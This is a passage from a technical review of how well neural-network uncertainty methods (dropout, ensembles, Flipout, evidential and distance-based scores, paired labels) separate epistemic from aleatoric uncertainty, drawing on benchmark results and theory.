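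A high correlation doesn't prove failure either, because the two kinds of uncertainty can occur together. Ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet's training set, so a network sees fewer of the images that are hardest to label. De Jong and colleagues prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated across a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. It therefore matters how much of an observed correlation reflects correlation between the true uncertainties.

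### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by reimplementing 19 methods and comparing them on 13 tasks. On ImageNet, they started every method from the same pretrained network and trained it for 50 more passes through the data. Twelve of the methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, produce a distribution of predictions that the formulas can split into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

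Rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order. The aleatoric and epistemic scores from the entropy formula had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet for all twelve methods, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of them. The Bregman decomposition, another way of splitting the uncertainty, gave similar results.

To estimate how much of this correlation was unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric score with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same images. The rank correlation between this disagreement and the methods' epistemic scores was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the much higher correlations between the computed scores result from a flaw in the formulas.

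The figure of 0.45 probably understates the overlap between the two uncertainties. Mucsányi and colleagues also tested how well each method could predict the annotators' disagreement, using the best of up to fourteen ways of turning its predictions into a score. Almost all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46, so 0.45 is close to the highest that any score achieved, including scores meant for aleatoric uncertainty. Label disagreement is a noisy measure with many ties, and noise lowers every correlation with it. For example, if its correlation with the true ambiguity were only 0.6, a real overlap of 0.75 would appear as 0.45.

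A correlation of 0.78 on ImageNet might therefore mostly reflect a real relationship between the two kinds of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.99 is a problem for the user whatever its cause, because a threshold on either score would select nearly the same images.

Testing each score on the other's task gives stronger evidence. The epistemic scores predicted annotators' disagreement notably well, and the aleatoric scores were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images. Blur and similar damage can make the image itself ambiguous, which gives some reason for the aleatoric score to rise but does not explain why it detects corruption better than the epistemic score.

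Correlations can be lower when the two scores come from different calculations. For example, the uncertainty of an ordinary network and a separate measure of distance from the training data had a rank correlation of 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also calculates its two scores separately, and reports that one follows prediction errors and the other follows annotators' disagreement.

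### How Monte Carlo dropout fared

Monte Carlo dropout predicted its own errors on ImageNet about as well as newer methods did, but most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network. Dropout's epistemic score detected mildly corrupted images as well as its aleatoric and total scores did. The epistemic score fell behind the other two as the corruption became more severe, although stronger corruption should favour it.

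Mucsányi and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. More training data should lower the epistemic score and leave the aleatoric score unchanged. When the data increased from 10% to 100%, dropout's average epistemic score fell by 64%, from 0.103 to 0.037, but its aleatoric score fell by 74%, from 0.209 to 0.055. For a deep ensemble, the epistemic score fell more than the aleatoric score (77% compared with 64%), but the two were still far from separate.

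These results may not carry over to other data. The methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were almost unrelated for predicting annotators' disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.08. The correlation was 0.37 for detecting corrupted images.

### A score for disentanglement

De Jong and colleagues ran the two training-set tests on four datasets: CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wines, and brain recordings of people imagining movements. In the data test, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the examples, with more passes through the smaller sets so that every network got a similar amount of training. In the noise test, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels.

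They compared dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and deep ensembles of ten networks. DropConnect works like dropout but removes individual weights instead of whole units. The network trained with Flipout has a Gaussian distribution for each weight in one fully connected layer.

Accuracy falls in both tests, so de Jong and colleagues used the error rate to track the source of uncertainty being changed. They calculated the correlation between the error rate and each score's average over the test set. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with the entropy formula.

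| Method | Epistemic score, less data (ideal 1) | Aleatoric score, less data (ideal 0) | Aleatoric score, more noise (ideal 1) | Epistemic score, more noise (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.99 | −0.88 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| DropConnect | 0.92 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Flipout | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | −0.90 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

Each score mostly responded as it should to the change it was meant to detect, and the epistemic score responded only moderately to label noise. Both results favor the entropy formula. The main failure was that, for every method except Flipout, the aleatoric score fell as data were removed.

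Mucsányi and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, where the aleatoric score was highest with the least data. Training time may explain the difference. On a simple two-dimensional problem, de Jong and colleagues found that networks trained for a fixed number of passes over the data underfitted small training sets and gave higher estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. When this score changes with the size of the dataset, the change may therefore reflect the training schedule more than noise.

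To summarize the four correlations, de Jong and colleagues define the uncertainty disentanglement error:

$$\tfrac14\Big(|1 - r_{\text{epi, data}}| + |1 - r_{\text{alea, noise}}| + |r_{\text{alea, data}}| + |r_{\text{epi, noise}}|\Big)$$

It is zero for perfect separation. Using one total score for both numbers gives 0.5 if that score follows the error rate exactly, because the last two terms are 1. Two scores that respond to nothing also give 0.5, because the first two terms are 1. A method therefore has to score clearly below 0.5 to show any separation. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

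| Method | Entropy formula | Noisy class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flipout | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| DropConnect | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Dropout | 0.46 | 0.73 |

With the entropy formula, every method does better than 0.5, though dropout and DropConnect do so only narrowly. De Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best method, but Flipout has the lowest average error. Their figures for the ensemble on CIFAR-10 are also inconsistent. The four correlations give an error of 0.33, while the table of results by method lists 0.42. Using 0.33 would lower the ensemble's average error to 0.41, which is still higher than Flipout's.

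The last column shows results for Kendall and Gal's technique of adding noise to the class scores, where no method does better than 0.5. Part of this failure comes from the conversion into entropies, which gives a high "epistemic entropy" whenever two classes have nearly equal scores. Label noise pushes the class scores together, so its definition almost guarantees that epistemic entropy rises with label noise. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.98 for dropout and above 0.99 for the ensemble. These results are therefore weak evidence about the sampling methods.

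The dropout rate also affects how well the two uncertainties separate. In a larger network with dropout after every convolutional layer, de Jong and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The disentanglement error was lowest at 0.6, and accuracy barely changed up to 0.5. A user who picks the rate for accuracy alone could get noticeably worse separation than the method can achieve.

### A favourable result on ImageNet

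The best result for the epistemic score comes from three networks that de Jong and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet. The ensemble's mutual information had a correlation of 0.97 with the error rate as data were removed, but only 0.015 as label noise increased. Two alternatives, based on the variance between networks and on the KL divergence between pairs of them, had correlations of 0.64 and 0.69 with label noise. The aleatoric score again failed, with an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the amount of data. One score can therefore work well on average even if the two are highly correlated, as Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet.

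The evidence is thin, however. To save computation, de Jong and colleagues used four noise levels, four dataset sizes and a single run. A score can also change with noise and still have a correlation near zero. If it rose from 1 to 2 at moderate noise and returned to 1 at high noise, its correlation with a steadily rising error rate would be zero. On CIFAR-10, mutual information did fall once all the labels were random.

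De Jong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Their measure averages over a whole test set, so it cannot show whether the split works for individual inputs. A method could give every image the same two numbers, one based on the size of the training set and the other on the share of shuffled labels, and still have a disentanglement error near zero. Those numbers would be useless for deciding which scan to send to a panel. Mucsányi and colleagues' tests compare individual images but do not control the sources of uncertainty.

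Data with a known answer for each input would combine the two approaches. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses such data to benchmark 21 regression methods across 312 combinations of dataset, noise type, prior and data coverage. It tunes each method on the likelihood of its total prediction, so the tuning does not reward a correct split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The same is true whenever a user tunes a dropout rate or noise level on held-out likelihood.

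### Pretrained networks

The separation looks much worse for pretrained networks, which most users start from. De Jong and colleagues took three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and repeated both tests.

| Correlation with the error rate | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic score, more label noise | 0.312 | 0.985 |
| Aleatoric score, less data | −0.902 | 0.904 |
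| Disentanglement error | 0.33 | 0.55 |

De Jong and colleagues report the 0.985 inconsistently. In their table, as in this report, it is the correlation for the epistemic score under label noise, but in their text it is the correlation for the aleatoric score in the data test. Both unwanted correlations are above 0.9 either way. The aleatoric score was already sensitive to the amount of data in the networks trained from scratch, but in the opposite direction. Pretraining seems to have added a nearly perfect correlation between the epistemic score and label noise. The epistemic score was also very small throughout, as expected from three networks that began with identical weights.

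The two ensembles differed in size and depth as well as pretraining. The one trained from scratch had ten small networks with three convolutional layers each, while the pretrained one had three much deeper networks. A fair comparison would change only the starting weights.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, independently reached a similar conclusion with variational networks. They compared mutual information with an approximation to it, the sum over classes of $\mathrm{Var}(p_k)/(2\bar p_k)$. The sum was less sensitive to added label noise than mutual information was when they trained the whole network as a Bayesian network. Starting from pretrained weights made both scores much worse. They conclude that the quality of the approximate posterior matters at least as much as the choice of score.

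### Flipout without a prior

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had earlier reached a very different conclusion about Flipout. They tested the same four kinds of method on a noisy curve and on photographs of faces, and Flipout estimated almost no epistemic uncertainty in either case. They advised against using it to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

They suspected that Flipout's variance reduction was the cause, but it reduces the variance of the gradients during training, not of the fitted distribution. A likelier cause is that they had disabled the prior, because without the KL term, training shrinks the distribution towards a single network. De Jong and colleagues kept a prior, and their Flipout score rose as data were removed. But a correlation does not depend on the size of the scores, so the good result does not show that Flipout's epistemic scores were large enough to be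 useful.

The curve experiment had 1,000 training points between 0 and 10 and test points up to 15, with noise that grew along the curve. Dropout and DropConnect overestimated epistemic uncertainty where data were plentiful. Beyond 10, ensembles and Flipout predicted constant noise, although the true noise kept growing.

Ten people had labeled each face with one of eight emotions, and Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori examined the five images with the most disagreement. The aleatoric probabilities usually resembled the annotators' choices, while the epistemic ones varied more between methods. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori rated ensembles best overall, but they relied mainly on plots and a handful of images, so their judgment deserves less weight than the later benchmarks.

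### Unfamiliar classes and active learning

De Jong and colleagues also left one class out of training at a time and measured how well each score detected it. The aleatoric score's AUROC should have been close to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. With the entropy formula, dropout's aleatoric score averaged 0.72 over the four datasets, compared with 0.65 for its epistemic score. For deep ensembles, both averaged 0.74. This agrees with the results on corrupted images and with Christensen and colleagues' findings on unfamiliar ones. Detecting unfamiliar inputs well is therefore weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty.

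Active learning is a weak test too. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared several ways of choosing new training examples. One used the model's true regret, the gap between its expected loss and the lowest achievable loss, which is what an epistemic score is supposed to estimate. In one experiment, choosing by true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them, choosing by the method's own epistemic or total score worked better. Since an imperfect estimate can work better than the true value, success at active learning doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

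### Ambiguous questions for language models

A language model may give varying answers because a question has several valid readings or because the model lacks the information to answer it. In tests, uncertainty estimates have mostly failed to separate these two causes. Grünefeld and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues as showing that existing estimators become almost random once aleatoric uncertainty is more than trivial. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that mutual information also performed very poorly, especially on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, and that even combinations of scores did not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

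Some newer methods generate several clarifications of a question, have the model answer each version, and count the disagreement between the answers as aleatoric uncertainty. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) found that ambiguous questions tended to get higher aleatoric scores than clear ones across several underlying models. This is encouraging, but it tests only whether the aleatoric score rises with ambiguity. A full test would also check whether that score stays low for clear questions that the model cannot answer.

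The aleatoric estimate on such questions can include variation that comes from the model itself, a problem *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls "epistemic leakage". A model that is guessing, for instance, can give different answers to clarifications that all mean the same thing. The paper argues that the answers are often unnecessary for measuring ambiguity, because when each reading leads to its own reliable answer, the answers contain no more information about the ambiguity than the readings do.

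### Pruned networks

None of these benchmarks includes spike-and-slab variational inference, DALorRA, Masksembles, Prune and Tune Ensembles or Hydra Ensembles. Whether these methods' scores separate the two kinds of uncertainty is an open question. The radio-galaxy study computed both scores for pruned networks, but it did not change one source of uncertainty at a time.

Researchers have not tested stochastic pruning with learned probabilities in these studies, but they have tested DropConnect, which removes all weights with the same fixed probability. Its average disentanglement error was 0.46, about the same as dropout's. On the brain recordings, its epistemic score rose as training data were added, when it should have fallen. Learned probabilities might do better because they can respond to the amount of data.

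The results on pretrained networks are a particular concern for pruned ensembles, because Hydra Ensembles and Prune and Tune Ensembles both start from copies of one trained network, much like the ensemble in which the two scores were almost completely mixed. Different masks may restore some of the missing disagreement, as they did for Hydra. The reduced version of de Jong and colleagues' test, with four noise levels and four dataset sizes, would need only seven training sets. The parent network would have to be retrained on each one, because otherwise it would already have learned from the clean and complete data.

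## Why the separation fails and what improves it

The two scores can fail to separate for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Researchers may mean different things by "aleatoric" and "epistemic", the formulas may not measure what their names suggest, or the sampled networks may agree where they should differ.

### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, collected seven definitions from the literature and found that some contradict one another even for a single input with two possible labels. Suppose only two models remain plausible after training, one giving a positive label probability 0 and the other probability 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of plausible models, it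 is close to zero, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar examples the network has seen.

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve leaves some error, however much data there is. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because even the best straight line has it, while others disagree because a curve would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that the label matters because a practitioner who considers the error irreducible may never try a better model.

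Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much of the confusion to the use of one name for several quantities. For example, "epistemic uncertainty" can mean the amount by which a prediction's entropy would fall after unlimited further data, or the current mutual information. Mutual information is only an estimate of that fall, and it can be far off. Before any tosses of the earlier coin, the entropy of the next toss is 0.693 nats and the mutual information is 0.193. Unlimited tosses would not lower the entropy at all if the coin is fair, but would lower it by the full 0.693 if the coin always lands heads. The 0.193 is the average fall over all possible biases, and the fall for almost any particular coin will be different.

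More data can raise the entropy. After one toss that lands heads, the averaged probability of heads is 2/3 and the entropy is 0.637. If the coin is fair, further tosses will eventually raise the entropy to 0.693. The mutual information after the first toss is 0.137, but because mutual information can never be negative, it cannot indicate such a rise.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose replacing the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" with definitions based on decisions. They define a prediction's uncertainty as the loss its user expects from the best available action. This is the variance for squared error, and the entropy when the loss is the negative log of the outcome's predicted probability. The reducible part is how much the expected loss should fall after more data, and it depends on how the data are collected.

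How data is collected matters because more data of the same kind cannot remove some kinds of ignorance. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs are identical in every training example, and the label always matches them. On a new case where the inputs differ, half of the plausible networks might predict the label from one input and half from the other. The aleatoric score is then 0 and the epistemic score is 0.693. More examples with identical inputs will never change these scores, but a single labelled example with differing inputs is enough to determine which input the label matches. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) uses a noiseless case with these properties to prove that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the mutual information and the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

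Other researchers keep the distinction. Sale and colleagues argued in 2026 that its alleged failures are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" (quoted in Alamri, Caprio and Brown's 2026 paper *Subjective Risk Decomposition*). Alamri and colleagues suggest always asking which resource could reduce an uncertainty, such as more data, a larger model or more computation. Even Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, as long as researchers say what they mean by them and what they will use the scores for.

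Stating the definitions is sensible but does not explain most of the test results. De Jong and colleagues specified in advance what each score should respond to, but the aleatoric score still changed with the amount of data.

### What mutual information measures

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed six properties that good measures should have and checked the entropy formula against them. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every possible probability is equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. Mutual information violates this property. It is 0.193 nats for a uniform belief about a coin's bias but 0.693 nats for the belief that the coin either always or never lands heads, even though the second belief rules out every bias in between.

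Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. If a coin is known to land heads either always or never, one toss settles which, but one toss barely narrows a uniform belief about the coin's probability of heads. Mutual information is higher in the first case, so it correctly ranks the two cases by how much we would learn from the next label.

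This fits an otherwise puzzling result from active learning. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, the entropy of the averaged prediction estimated the long-run fall in entropy better than mutual information did, yet choosing examples by mutual information produced more accurate models. In separate tests on simple models, mutual information was closer to what one further observation would reveal about the parameters, and active learning usually concerns only the next few labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that this holds in general, but it suggests that mutual information can be useful for choosing the next example to label even when it poorly estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove.

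Another of the six properties is that moving a belief without changing its spread should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information violates this as well, because it is higher for the same spread when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Jain and Bates consider this behaviour reasonable, because if the outcome is nearly certain but the predictions vary, more data should be able to remove most of the uncertainty.

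Wimmer and colleagues are mistaken about a third alleged violation, that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Such a spread leaves the entropy of the averaged prediction unchanged and cannot raise the average entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the first quantity minus the second, so it cannot fall. Their example compares beliefs with means of 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test the property.

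Their objection to adding the two parts is harder to answer. Before any data arrive, both total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a very noisy process. The entropy formula avoids this because its initial aleatoric estimate is the average entropy over every possible bias. For a coin with a uniform prior over its bias, that estimate is 0.5 nats, whatever the coin's actual bias.

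The epistemic and aleatoric scores must add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction, so an error in one causes an opposite error in the other. If the sampled networks make predictions that are too similar while their average stays at 50–50, the missing epistemic uncertainty appears in the aleatoric score. The sampling method can therefore determine which score rises. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on shapes that were nearly square. A deep ensemble's aleatoric score rose, roughly as they expected. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network, put most of the uncertainty in the epistemic score. Near-squares are ambiguous and were also missing from the training set, so neither result is clearly wrong, but a user would draw opposite conclusions from them.

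### Pairs of scores that cannot occur

Using only a few samples also limits the possible scores, regardless of the data. Christensen and colleagues showed that many combinations of aleatoric and epistemic scores are impossible with a finite number of networks. For example, with two networks and two classes, an aleatoric score of exactly zero means that both networks are certain. The epistemic score can then only be 0, if they agree, or 0.693, if they disagree.

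When the aleatoric score is above zero, the boundary of the possible region comes from pairs in which one network is certain and the other gives the second class a probability $s$. Writing $h(s)$ for the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities $s$ and $1-s$, the scores on the boundary are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \tfrac12 h(s), \qquad \text{total} = h(s/2)$$

The aleatoric score is 0.163 at both $s = 0.1$ and $s = 0.9$, but the epistemic score is 0.036 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.526 at $s = 0.9$. Two networks with an aleatoric score of 0.163 must therefore have an epistemic score of at most 0.036 or at least 0.526.

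On the boundary, $N-1$ of the $N$ networks are certain, so the aleatoric score is $h(s)/N$. This is at most $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.347 for two networks and 0.069 for ten. Above that value the restriction disappears, so ten networks with an aleatoric score of 0.163 have no gap in their possible epistemic scores. With an aleatoric score of 0.033, they cannot have an epistemic score between 0.023 and 0.270. Christensen and colleagues proved that these curves form the boundary for two classes. For more classes, this is a conjecture supported by their simulations and trained networks.

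The boundary also limits the epistemic share of total uncertainty when the networks are confident. The table shows the two-class result for averaged predictions in which the less likely class has a small probability.

| Probability of the less likely class | Largest epistemic share, 2 networks | Largest epistemic share, 10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 65% |
| 1% | 12% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 29% |

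Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, which moves them down the table. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, sampling them with ensembles or dropout. As the networks grew, both scores fell, and the epistemic share dropped to about 20% in the largest ones. Accuracy and detection of unfamiliar classes improved, so the smaller scores did not come from worse models.

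Adding networks to an ensemble raised the epistemic share. But the average epistemic score stayed mostly flat once Christensen and colleagues corrected for small-sample bias, so the extra networks seem mainly to remove that bias. Adding them also had no clear effect on how well the epistemic and aleatoric scores separated. The structural limit is therefore a reason to distrust a five-member ensemble's epistemic score on confident predictions, but it cannot be the main cause of the mixing.

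Some researchers change the formula instead of the number of networks. One alternative averages the KL divergence between every pair of networks, so it never compares a network with an average that it helped to form. Ten networks require 90 comparisons and a hundred require 9,900. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, propose a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of networks. It multiplies each class probability by a gate

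$$\Gamma = 1 - e^{-\bar p/(k s)}$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. Here $\bar p$ is the average probability of the class, $s$ is its standard deviation across networks and $k$ is an adjustable constant. With $k = 1$ and an average of 0.5, the gate is 0.99 if the standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.63 if it is 0.5, so disagreement reduces a class's influence. Gillis and colleagues report uncertainty estimates competitive with those of entropy-based methods.

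Both alternatives can make better use of the existing disagreement, but neither guarantees a cleaner separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In de Jong and colleagues' ImageNet test, a pairwise score followed label noise far more closely than mutual information did.

### Less disagreement in larger networks

Researchers had observed the shrinking epistemic score before anyone worked out these limits. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Fellaji and Pennerath found that epistemic uncertainty becomes small as models grow, even when training data are scarce. Fellaji and Pennerath called this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". One would expect the opposite, since a larger model has more weights to determine from the same data.

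Andreas Kirsch has proposed that a large network behaves like an ensemble inside a single model. If its output is the average of $K$ independent parts, each with variance $v$ across training runs, then the variance between complete networks is $v/K$, so going from one part to four cuts it by three quarters. Kirsch tested this idea on wider networks and on ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles, and the results fit. Averaging ten networks into each member reduces the disagreement between members even with no new data.

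Some of that reduction is justified, because averaging removes random errors and improves the prediction. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the parts share. If every part overestimates a probability by 0.2, the average does too, and this error stays at 0.2 as $K$ grows, even though the measured spread approaches zero.

### Errors that every sampled network makes

In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) mainly object that sampled networks can share the same error. A trained network's expected error comes from noise in the outcome, variation between networks, and bias, which is the gap between the average network and the truth. Sampling weights can reveal only the variation. Bias can come from a model class that does not contain the truth or from training that favours overly smooth functions, and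 in both cases the samples share it.

In regression, the aleatoric score includes the bias. A network learns its noise variance from its squared errors, which include the square of the bias. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every network's prediction is too high by 0.5, the networks learn a noise variance of 0.26. Their means agree, so the epistemic variance is zero. The formula therefore classifies the bias as noise, even though a better model would remove it.

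Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data from a function that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left of their plot and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. In that region, it greatly overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and reported low epistemic uncertainty. Someone using those scores to choose new training examples would have little reason to sample where more data would help most.

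They also measured how much of the variation an ensemble captures. They generated 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each, so that both the data and the random starting points varied. An ordinary ensemble trains every member on the same dataset, so its spread reflected only the randomness of training. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a resampled copy of the data, should also capture some of the variation from the data, but its estimate was still too low.

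Jain and Bates are more favourable to ensembles. In their classification experiments, randomness in training contributed more to epistemic uncertainty than the choice of data did, so an ensemble would capture the larger part. The two studies are compatible because an ensemble can capture most of the variation and still underestimate the total. Comparing similarly trained networks cannot reveal bias, so neither result helps with it.

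In classification, too, a wrong model class can make model error look like noise in the data. Alamri and colleagues simulated two classes with a curved boundary and known probabilities. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data it was trained on. So did neural networks with one or two hidden units. A user who had only tried adding data would have called this excess uncertainty aleatoric, but making the networks wider removed it. With just 200 training examples, however, the wide networks became overconfident, so a larger model helps only when there are enough data to fit it.

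Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias on held-out data and treating an epistemic score as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. This is a reasonable way to account for bias, but the score is not a reliable lower bound for every method, because dropout and mean-field fits can both overstate the exact variance.

### Learning epistemic uncertainty from a loss

Some methods avoid sampling. An evidential network runs once and outputs a distribution $Q$ over the class probabilities, such as a Beta distribution for two classes. A wide $Q$ is supposed to indicate high epistemic uncertainty. The width is hard to train because the training set contains labels, not probabilities.

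One option is to score the average probability under $Q$. If the average is 0.5, the loss for any label is the same whether $Q$ is uniform, which represents ignorance, or puts all its weight on 0.5, which represents knowledge that the coin is fair. Another option is to average the loss for each probability over $Q$. That average is lowest when $Q$ puts all its weight on the best probability, so training removes the spread even if there are only a few examples.

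*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that minimizing a loss of this kind does not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps $Q$ from collapsing. According to Jiménez and colleagues, later analyses found that this penalty tightly controls the resulting estimates. The estimates may still rank inputs usefully, but their size depends on how the penalty was set during training.

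### Pairing two separately built scores

If one set of predictions cannot support two independent scores, a user can calculate them from different things. The pair with a rank correlation of only 0.15 in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark combined the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax output with a Mahalanobis distance. This distance uses the features $\phi$ that the network computes before its last layer. The user records the average features $m_k$ of each class in the training set and their covariance $S$, and takes the distance to the nearest class:

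$$d^2 = \min_k\; (\phi - m_k)^\top S^{-1} (\phi - m_k)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count more where the training features vary little. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 0.5 in one feature contributes 25 to $d^2$ when that feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 when it has a standard deviation of 1. The method needs one trained network and access to its training data, and it adds almost no time to each prediction.

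Feature-density methods extend this idea by estimating how common an input's features were in training. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a version that abstains if the input is too far from the training data or if the softmax output is too uncertain. A clinic could use the density to flag an unfamiliar scanner and the softmax output to flag a disputed scan, without having to label either score "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

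The pair is a limited measure of epistemic uncertainty. Copying every training example ten times leaves the means, covariances and densities unchanged, so these scores share the flaw that Osband found in dropout. They measure how unusual an input is rather than how firmly the data determine the answer. They also depend on the network giving unfamiliar inputs unusual features, and they cannot detect bias on familiar inputs. In Jiménez and colleagues' simulation, a distance score would not have detected that the ensemble was missing the oscillations.

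Predicting a model's error directly can detect bias. Jiménez and colleagues describe a method by Lahlou and colleagues that trains a second model on the first one's errors on held-out data, then estimates how far those errors exceed the lowest achievable error. Observed errors include noise, so isolating the excess requires a separate estimate of the noise, and one label per input is usually not enough to get one without further assumptions.

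### Several labels for the same input

Repeated labels can supply that estimate. Suppose a network gives a large group of images the same probability, 0.5, of being malignant. The images might all be ambiguous, each equally likely to be labeled malignant or benign, or half might be clearly malignant and half clearly benign, and the network has not learned to tell them apart. One label per image can't distinguish these cases, because about half the labels are "malignant" in both. With two independent labels per image, the labels would disagree on about half the images in the first case and on very few in the second.

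| True probabilities in the group | "Malignant" labels | Pairs that disagree | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 50% | 18% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

If an image's true probability is $\theta$, its two labels disagree with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. Half of the disagreement rate is therefore the group's average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, the aleatoric part of the variance split. The epistemic part is the covariance between the two labels:

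$$P(\text{both malignant}) - P(\text{malignant})^2 = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] - \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

This variance is also the average squared gap between the network's predicted probability of 0.5 and the true probabilities. Unlike the spread of sampled weights, it includes errors caused by bias or a wrong model class, because it compares the network with the labels rather than with other networks.

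In 2024, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a network to predict pairs of labels, so that it can use the first label to predict the second. If the network's probability is already correct, the first label doesn't improve the prediction. In the last row of the table, the first label determines the second, so the prediction should change from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The size of the change measures the network's epistemic uncertainty. This works only if the predicted pair probabilities are calibrated, which the user can check on held-out pairs.

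Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues generalized the idea from pairs to any number of labels in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Higher-order calibration compares a predicted distribution over probabilities with how the true probabilities vary among all the inputs that receive that prediction, whereas ordinary calibration checks a single probability. When the two distributions match, the aleatoric estimate equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arise, and the same check applies to existing ensembles and Bayesian networks. Two labels per input are enough to separate the uncertainties when they are measured by variance, but estimating entropy accurately takes more labels because it is not a simple function of pairs.

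The guarantee covers averages over inputs from the same source as the repeated labels. It does not cover an individual scan, and it would not carry over to a new scanner. The labels must also be independent of each other given the image. Two readers with the same blind spot will agree on a scan they both misread, and the method will count their agreement as a lack of noise.

In British breast screening, the two readings of each mammogram could supply the pairs of labels. But if the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, the labels are not independent, and the readers will disagree too rarely. The readings also measure uncertainty about what a reader will decide. Whether a woman has cancer is a single outcome that cannot be sampled twice, so the clinic still has only one label per scan for that question.

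## Bounding the average error of a randomly pruned network

A clinic with only one label per scan cannot check how much of its network's error is aleatoric, but it can still put an upper limit on the total error. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is an upper limit on the average error of a randomly drawn network on new data from the same source, and it holds with a stated probability.

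A PAC-Bayes bound suits networks with random weights or masks because it limits the average error over a distribution of networks. That distribution does not have to resemble the Bayesian posterior, so the bound is valid even when mean-field inference approximates the posterior poorly, as it often does. However, the bound may be too high to be useful.

### The theorem and its prior

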